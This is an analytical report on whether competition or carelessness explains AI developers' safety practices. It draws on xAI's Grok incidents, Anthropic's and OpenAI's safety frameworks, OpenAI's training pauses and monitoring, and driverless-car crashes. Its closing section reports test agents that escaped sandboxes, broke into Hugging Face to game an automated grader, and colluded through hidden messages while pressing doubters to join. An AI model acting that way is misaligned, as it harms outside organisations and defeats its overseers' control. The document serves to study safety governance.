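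Competition could explain these shared omissions, but so could an industry-wide lag like that of the tug owners without radios, or the fact that nobody yet knows how to control such systems. According to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), the institute's president blamed cutthroat competition and a lack of regulation for the poor grades. So although his institute published the best evidence that developers differ in care, he does not think carelessness is the whole story.

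SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the safety frameworks. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), it scores 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from other dangerous industries. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that 0 per cent on a criterion means the framework does not mention the principle, and 100 per cent means exemplary practice. In July 2025 the scores of five leading companies ranged from 35 per cent for Anthropic to 18 per cent for xAI. The Future of Life Institute's experts used SaferAI's indicators when they graded frameworks in 2026, and their grades ranged from B- to F.

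### What xAI left out

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on Musk's social network X. In May 2025 Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. It promised to review every future change and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

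On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had just given it new instructions, including to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI said the faulty instructions were in use for 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts. Testing the instructions on a few hundred hostile posts would probably have exposed the problem, and the monitoring that xAI had promised in May should have caught it much sooner.

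The next day xAI launched Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model. xAI published one in August. Google had also released a version of Gemini 2.5 that spring before publishing the model's safety report.

The second failure did more harm. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok without the poster's permission. Users told Grok to put women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of them showing children.

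In mid-January 2026 xAI announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. It could have done this before the launch, and it had reason to, because in August 2025 a reporter for The Verge had found that Grok's video tool produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. Other companies' safeguards also failed in some cases. WIRED reported that December that people were making bikini deepfakes with Google's and OpenAI's chatbots, but those chatbots did not publish the pictures on a social network.

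For both failures, the answer is yes on the care test, no on the knowledge test and doubtful on the rivalry test. Musk wanted a chatbot that refused less than its competitors, partly to attract users and partly because of his own opinion about what chatbots should say. He might have wanted the same thing without any competitors.

Neither failure was close to a catastrophe, but the Future of Life Institute's experts found similar gaps in xAI's precautions against catastrophic risks. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure for using dangerous test results to decide whether to release a model. xAI also faced little commercial penalty. Six days after the Hitler posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million.

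### Moonshot's restraint

When the Beijing company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, it deliberately made the model worse at hacking. It could have used competition as an excuse not to. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, and the UK AI Security Institute had estimated that such open models were four to seven months behind the leading ones, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

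Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises, while trying to preserve general coding skills. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

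Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of its possible improvement on this test. This restraint is modest, because the filtered model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking ability with a model that anyone can download, and a company that is behind can usually do that without giving up much.

Fear of regulation may also have played a part. A week before the release, China proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that generate malware. But a developer has to filter training data before it trains the model, so Moonshot had probably made its decision before the proposal appeared, unless it knew the proposal was coming.

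The commercial cost seems to have been small. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises the model's progress in coding, 3D modelling and financial research, none of which requires much hacking skill. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on 3 December K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a general index of AI progress. Some customers did lose something, because organisations can use a model that is good at hacking to find flaws in their own software.

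Moonshot's decision is good evidence that a company can take a precaution while trying to catch up, but weaker evidence that it can take precautions that would set it back further, such as holding back a finished model for three months while rivals launch theirs.

### Three driverless-car companies

AI developers have no record of catastrophes to compare, but driverless-car companies have crash records, and three of them competed for the same market.

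Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber had disabled the car's emergency brake, but that was only one of its failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's operator had been looking at her phone. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one and did little to check that the remaining operator was paying attention. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified Herzberg at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path.

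The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak supervision as contributing factors. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no manager responsible for safety. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators per car and kept the manufacturer's emergency braking system switched on, so both precautions had been available before.

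Cruise, which belonged mostly to General Motors, is easier to compare with Waymo, a sister company of Google, because both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under the same regulators. In August 2023 California allowed both to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

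Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Few engineers would have thought to test for this sequence of events, so the software's mistake may have come partly from ignorance. But ignorance does not explain why Cruise's staff, who tried to show regulators a video of the crash over a poor internet connection, did not tell them about the dragging. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

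Waymo, meanwhile, kept growing and was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. In its own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

But the same article reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways that November, after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then suspended freeway trips nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no remedy yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

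Waymo's record is good evidence about ordinary injuries but weak evidence about the worst crashes. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death, so at that rate Waymo's 270 million miles would have produced only three or four deaths. The mileage so far can't rule out that a company is much better than human drivers at avoiding small collisions but no better at avoiding rare disasters. AI developers' everyday safety records are also weak evidence about how well they would avoid rare disasters.

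Still, the three companies faced similar competition and had very different results, as the carelessness explanation predicts. The careless companies also lost, partly because the injuries were visible and easy to trace to one car, and partly because officials could investigate the company and revoke its permits. By contrast, a developer that cuts its tests for biological weapons may do no visible harm for years.

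### Documents and behaviour

A company might raise its grade by improving what it discloses, without making its models any safer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Similarly, SaferAI's founder said in 2025 that Google had scored low in SaferAI's ratings despite some good safety research, because Google's policies contained few firm commitments.

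Leaving out the domain that rewards companies for sharing information, and averaging the letter grades in the other five, changes the index's ranking only by swapping Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were almost tied already. Ranking the companies on current harms alone, the domain closest to real outcomes, changes the order more. Meta falls below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind remain the top three.

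Researchers can also attack the models directly instead of relying on the documents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often an attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. In November 2026, a single attempt succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fare worst and that leading models differ widely in how they behave when they act on their own.

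FAR.AI, a safety research group, tested four developers' safeguards under the same conditions and found that two held up and two were easily broken. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a minimum standard that includes only defences some developers already use. A developer that falls short of it is omitting known, available precautions, which meets most of the definition of carelessness.

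The companies therefore do differ, but tests of their models do not always rank them in the same order as the documents do. A good grade also does not mean that a company is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest grades, but *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that both admitted in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, while running without some of the usual safeguards.

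Published comparisons may change how companies behave. The Future of Life Institute hopes that its grades will damage the reputations of careless companies and so offset some of the competitive pressure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index for customers that scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. If customers used it to choose between models, competition would reward this kind of care, much as it does in Tsoy's model of travel agencies.

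### Money and position in the race

Wealth alone does not explain why some developers are more careful than others. Safety tests cost money, and Mistral and Z.ai have far less of it than Google, but Meta is much richer than Anthropic and has a much lower safety grade. xAI announced in January 2026 that it had raised $20 billion, at a time when users were still making sexualised pictures with Grok. Cruise also had plenty of money, since General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on it by the time it gave up. Lack of money is also a weak excuse under the Hand rule, which does not consider how much money a company has.

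A company's position in the race is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because companies in the same market, like the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, face different amounts of pressure. Waymo began as a Google driverless car project in 2009, several years before Uber began working on them, so it had more time to be careful. Shortly after the Tempe crash, The New York Times reported that Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo's averaged about 5,600. xAI, founded in 2023, also started well behind its main rivals.

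Some of the apparent difference in character may therefore be an effect of competition. It is fairer to compare companies that are all behind. Among these, xAI's grade fell while Meta's rose, and Moonshot gave up some of its model's abilities. This suggests that managers have a choice even when they are trying to catch up, though three companies are too few to show how often they use it.

### The least careful company

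Even if carelessness explains most of the differences, one careless company can defeat the others' precautions. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model provides it. Higher standards at Anthropic would not stop that person if xAI's or Mistral's model gave the help, so for this kind of danger the lowest grades matter more than the average.

A careless company may also push its rivals to hurry. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts observed that developers' safety frameworks do not require them to apply the frameworks strictly when competitors do not follow similar practices. The institute considers this an incentive for a collective race to the bottom. Another of the experts, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in a statement published with the institute's grades that the race had become more extreme and that companies had backed away from earlier commitments.

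However, the companies with the worst grades do not seem to be setting the pace. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose which companies to grade. The strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the three best grades. If these three are in a hurry, the pressure probably comes more from one another than from a reckless outsider.

A careless company that is close enough behind the leader can still put pressure on it, as in Armstrong's model. Grades cannot show whether this is happening, because they measure how careful each company is, not why. Better evidence comes from when the leading companies loosened their own rules and the reasons they gave.

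## What developers' policies and decisions show about competitive pressure

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest safety grades, both account for careless rivals in their safety frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause, largely because it feared its rivals would not pause too. Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Yet OpenAI twice halted some of its most advanced training in the summer and autumn of 2026, with no guarantee that anyone else would stop.

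### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its if-then rules required Anthropic to have a stricter set of safeguards ready if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause development and release, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

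Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would turn it into law, and it considers the result a partial success (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. Rivals can therefore copy each other's precautions as well as their shortcuts.

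The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, had a footnote allowing an exception based on what rivals did, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to any case where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

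Anthropic also loosened several rules without mentioning rivals, according to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026):

- In October 2024 it lengthened one of the intervals between full rounds of tests from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had made its teams test often rather than thoroughly.
- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
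- In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that a few dishonest employees added little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to prevent.

These reasons may be good ones. But each change also saved Anthropic work, and a company without rivals would have welcomed that too.

### What version 3.0 changed

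Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic can't reduce to an acceptable level | Pause training or release | No general commitment to pause |
| Rivals' conduct | Start with strict safeguards, and relax them if rivals have weaker ones | Start with safeguards Anthropic can manage alone, and add stricter ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
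| Protection of the weights against theft by states | Required for some future models | Recommended for the industry |
| Safety goals for the coming years | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public list of specific goals, which are not binding |
| Reports on overall risk | None required on a regular schedule | Every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic said it made the rewrite because it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, because governments had become more interested in economic competition than in safety, and because some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the strictest level of security for model weights was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security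 agencies.

Rivals matter more to this decision than the list suggests. A company that has promised to pause can keep that promise even if a safeguard is impossible. Anthropic objected that during a long pause other developers would continue, so those with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. By Anthropic's own account, the answer on the rivalry test is yes, because without rivals it could have kept the commitment.

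But Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for a race in which careful companies would fall behind, not responding to a rival that had overtaken it by cutting corners. In the race models, a developer will race just because it expects others to. Still, a forecast about rivals is weaker evidence than a rival's actual launch, because a company can choose a forecast that suits it.

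The change also doesn't show that Anthropic became careless in February. The company gave up a promise, but Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any safeguard already in place. The change would affect safety later, if a more dangerous model were ready before the safeguards it needed.

### When Anthropic will still wait

An appendix to version 3.0 describes how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. It promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defined in February as those that could double the pace of AI progress:

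- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are all safe.** If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

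If a competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race with a careless rival. When Anthropic is ahead, it promises to delay for safety by as much as its lead, but no more, which is how the leader behaves in *Racing to the Precipice*. A leader that does this with a small lead accepts a high risk of disaster, sometimes higher than if it had insisted on complete safety and let its rival win.

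The promise about safe competitors is also hard to trigger, because every competitor with highly capable models must be able to prove that its precautions are strong. Suppose there are five such competitors, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being able to do so. The chance that all five can is only 33 per cent. A single company that kept its precautions secret would release Anthropic from the promise.

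Anthropic added some checks on its use of this reasoning. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk from other companies' models, it must publish what it knows about those models' abilities and the companies' precautions. If the argument is a major part of the justification, the decision needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the board.

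The company revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the changes:

- In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. It described this as mainly a clarification, and it did not restore the old commitment.
- Later that month, it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.
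- In May, it rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model now reaches it by being able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists on a weapons team.
- In July, it limited guaranteed access to completely unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

Anthropic also changed its definition of a highly capable model, which determines when its promises to delay apply. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research when it would otherwise have halved. The pace stays the same, so under the July version this would not count as the dramatic acceleration that makes a model highly capable. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and progress in this example is steady. A critic could answer that the company would already depend heavily on AI to build its next models but would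 have no obligation to delay.

### What outside analysts thought

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the commitment to pause. They thought this made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, such a release would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, and a pause would have been a convincing warning to governments. A report in which the company admits to high risk and then defends the release would probably get less attention.

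They became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought Anthropic was very likely to pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean expensive safeguards or a halt. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the footnote, it would have had a similar reason to claim that its own model added little to the danger from other developers' models. They concluded that being honest about the constraints was better than making a promise the company would not keep.

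People disagree about how strong the promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described the old commitments to pause as "implied". Williams and Freund write that many people had understood them as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected that impression. Some of those people now trust the company's other commitments less.

In the same analysis, Williams and Freund identified precautions that Anthropic left out, and competition can't easily explain why. Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Williams and Freund thought both would be a relatively small burden. They also thought that a company that blames a lack of regulation should campaign harder for regulation.

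### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model with High abilities needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical abilities also needs them during development. Under a clause headed "Marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also meet three conditions:

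- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It remains more protective than the other developer and publishes information to support this claim.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would prevent the worst kind, in which two companies keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other until none are left. Suppose Alder's safeguards score 90 out of 100 and Birch's score 50. If both companies had this clause, Birch could not use it to go any lower, because it is already less protective than Alder. But Alder could still drop from 90 to 51 because of Birch's carelessness.

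Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other developers' models already pose when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning but may summarise or redact it, so outsiders may not learn how much rivals influenced the decision.

The clause still appears to be in force. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a companion document on new laws (OpenAI, 2026), it described the framework as the foundation of its approach. In August it announced that it would revise the framework, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied it on 1 September. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a new framework for training as work in progress.

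### Shorter tests

Neither company's policy shows how long testing takes in practice, and the main evidence on that comes from journalists. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside experts were getting days for evaluations that had once taken months. One person who tested GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months to do it, and testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

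METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time, about three weeks, before the model's release.

The best evidence that a rival made OpenAI rush concerns an earlier model, GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the model's safety tests into one week to meet a May launch date. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, and OpenAI launched the day before it. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

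These reports are credible, but it is hard to judge from them how careful developers are. Most of the sources are anonymous, and people with complaints are more likely to contact a journalist. The length of a test is also a poor guide to the amount of work done unless the number of testers is known. For example, five people working for 180 days do 900 days of work, and 50 people working for a week do 350. Switching from the first arrangement to the second cuts the time by 96 per cent but the work by only 61 per cent, before counting any help from automation. A new version of a familiar model may also need less testing than GPT-4 did.

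Extra staff can't speed up every test, however. Anthropic found that a laboratory trial of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. A company that waits for such results will fall behind one that doesn't, even if its other tests are efficient.

### OpenAI stops training

The strongest evidence that restraint is possible under competition comes from OpenAI in 2026. In July it paused staff access to a model built for long tasks, and much larger interruptions followed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the July pause, which the company made because the model had failed in ways that the usual tests had missed.

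On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's development and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, as its framework required.

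Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. It attributed the pause to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in July in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It used the time to strengthen and test the barriers around its research systems and to extend its monitoring. When it announced the pause, a significant number of other jobs had not restarted, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

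In the new monitoring system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the job.

OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their outputs. If monitored work took up 30 per cent of a company's computing power, monitoring it would need another 6 per cent. That is still a substantial amount to use on a precaution that customers can't see. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company would not pass the cost on to customers directly, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

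The next pause came after an AI agent in training found a gap, on 20 September, in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested for more gaps by attacking the system, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

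*OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The wider suspension may have been shorter, because *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving government websites. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company was running its frontier training without live internet access and requiring a review before a model could move from research to use by staff.

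### How much the pauses prove

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before the August announcement, Anthropic, a close rival of OpenAI, had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI stopped anyway, which weakens the argument that competition is a reason never to stop.

But the pauses were short, and both followed incidents. Less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had Critical hacking abilities and set out the safeguards for releasing it. The pauses show that a leading company will accept a delay of a few weeks, but not that it would accept the six months an unfinished safety test might require.

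OpenAI may also have paused training too late. In July, before it announced any pause, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in might already have crossed the line at which OpenAI's policy required one. In August, Fortune (2026) described the two-week pause as OpenAI's first of this kind in response to safety concerns, and noted that the policy had committed the company to stop at the Critical level. This written commitment therefore seems to have had some effect, which is an argument against Anthropic's decision to drop its own.

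OpenAI also had reasons other than safety to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Competition for staff can therefore encourage caution even when competition for customers discourages it. Another break-in could also have led to lawsuits or new regulation.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had also paused some training by early September and had built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's. The companies still presented their new models differently. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic advertised 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. Fewer interventions may mean weaker safeguards or more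 accurate ones, so the figure can't show which company was more careful.

### Testimony from inside

Some former employees say that commercial pressure weakens safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the company's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

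Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year over safety concerns. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take departing employees' shares. His willingness to lose the money makes his testimony more convincing, but it shows only that he was sincere. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that staff at AI companies were in a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" about whether to stop. These staff may work for what Shlegeris calls a rushed reasonable developer, but they may also be excusing themselves.

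More people spoke out or left in 2026. In February, Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were warning of growing dangers, and that some had resigned in protest. By August, several senior safety or ethics staff had left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. A resignation is weak evidence by itself, since safety researchers also leave for better jobs or to start companies.

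Altman has denied that OpenAI puts speed first, telling TIME magazine in August that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to Forkast. The pauses give his claim some support, but investors may push against putting safety first. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about catastrophe, although another told Axios that the company's warnings were credible.

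In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was part of the job.

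Without the messages, outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the researchers are right, the case would not show that competition caused the dismissals, since companies without competitors also dislike criticism. Competition may still have contributed, because a company with rivals has more to lose when information leaks. The researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, outsiders will hear less from staff from now on, and they can't take that as a sign that staff are satisfied.

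### A cause or an excuse

Suppose an AI developer, Alder, cancels a safety test and blames its competitor, Birch. Alder might be telling the truth, or it might have wanted to save the money anyway. What else we should expect Alder to do depends on which explanation is true.

If Birch is the real cause, Alder can be expected to keep the precautions that don't slow it down or lose it customers. Anthropic's record partly fits this. It kept its existing safeguards, and in April it gave its trust more power over outside reviews. But it did not adopt the easy commitments that Williams and Freund suggested, and it had earlier loosened other rules for reasons unrelated to rivals.

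The timing of a decision also helps show whether competition caused it. Reports that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat a rival's conference are stronger evidence of competitive pressure than version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which was rewritten for a race that may come later. This is true even though Anthropic states its reasons openly and OpenAI denies cutting corners.

A developer that moves fast because it fears its rivals should slow down when they do. OpenAI's pauses could have tested this on Anthropic, but Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models that summer, so it had other reasons to stop some of its training. A pause by one company would be a better test if its rival had not had an incident of its own.

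Finally, a company that can't slow down because of competition should want a rule that slows everyone, as the laboratories in Gan's model do. Both companies say they want this. Anthropic writes that outside bodies should judge every frontier developer's safety arguments, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to "shift incentives" so that safety can keep up. A company risks little by making such statements while a government is unlikely to act on them, and President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A company would show much more convincingly that it wants such a rule if it supported a particular law that would delay its own next model, especially if it kept doing so once the law looked likely to pass.

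The best evidence would be records made before a decision, like the Boeing test pilot's results. If a record showed that a company's managers had estimated both the benefit of four more weeks of testing and the sales they would lose to a named rival, and had rejected the delay because of the lost sales, there would be little doubt that competition caused the decision. No AI developer has published such a record. Anthropic's new rule requires it to describe its competitors whenever it relies on their risks to justify its own, which could eventually produce a similar record.

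Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite version 3.0 to justify weakening their own commitments. If that happens, Anthropic's change may help create the careless rivals it predicted, whether or not that prediction was the real reason for the change.

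## The AI test incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and has no commercial rivals, disclosed that models under test had attacked real organisations over the internet. Google confirmed similar cases in September. None of the attacks came close to a catastrophe, but most of the organisations that ran the tests published long accounts of what went wrong, including warnings their staff had received beforehand.

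Most of the incidents began in tests of hacking ability. The tester gives a model tools and lets it work alone for hours, as an "agent". Typically, the agent has to break into a computer and retrieve a piece of secret text called a flag. The test usually runs in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment that should keep the agent from reaching anything real. Testers switch off some of the safeguards that protect the public, because a model that refuses to hack would look less dangerous than it is. The sandbox then has to provide most of the protection.

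### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Agents escaped the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

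The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and that 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed with one another were among these 198. Most of the agents already had the right flag, but they believed that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face partly to get past this check, which OpenAI was not running.

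OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised it was wrong and refused to take part. Others had doubts but dropped them when another agent told them to go ahead.

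The agents got out by using software flaws that nobody had known about, which suggests ignorance as the cause. But OpenAI had received several warnings that agents were misusing its systems:

- **Late May:** a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security alarm led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, where they found agents exchanging messages and using the shared service to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
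- **5 July:** after the agents' activity had made the service crash, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They closed the gaps they knew of, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

The leaders who handled the response on 5 July either did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. At Three Mile Island, too, somebody had recognised the danger, but the warning had not reached the people who needed it.

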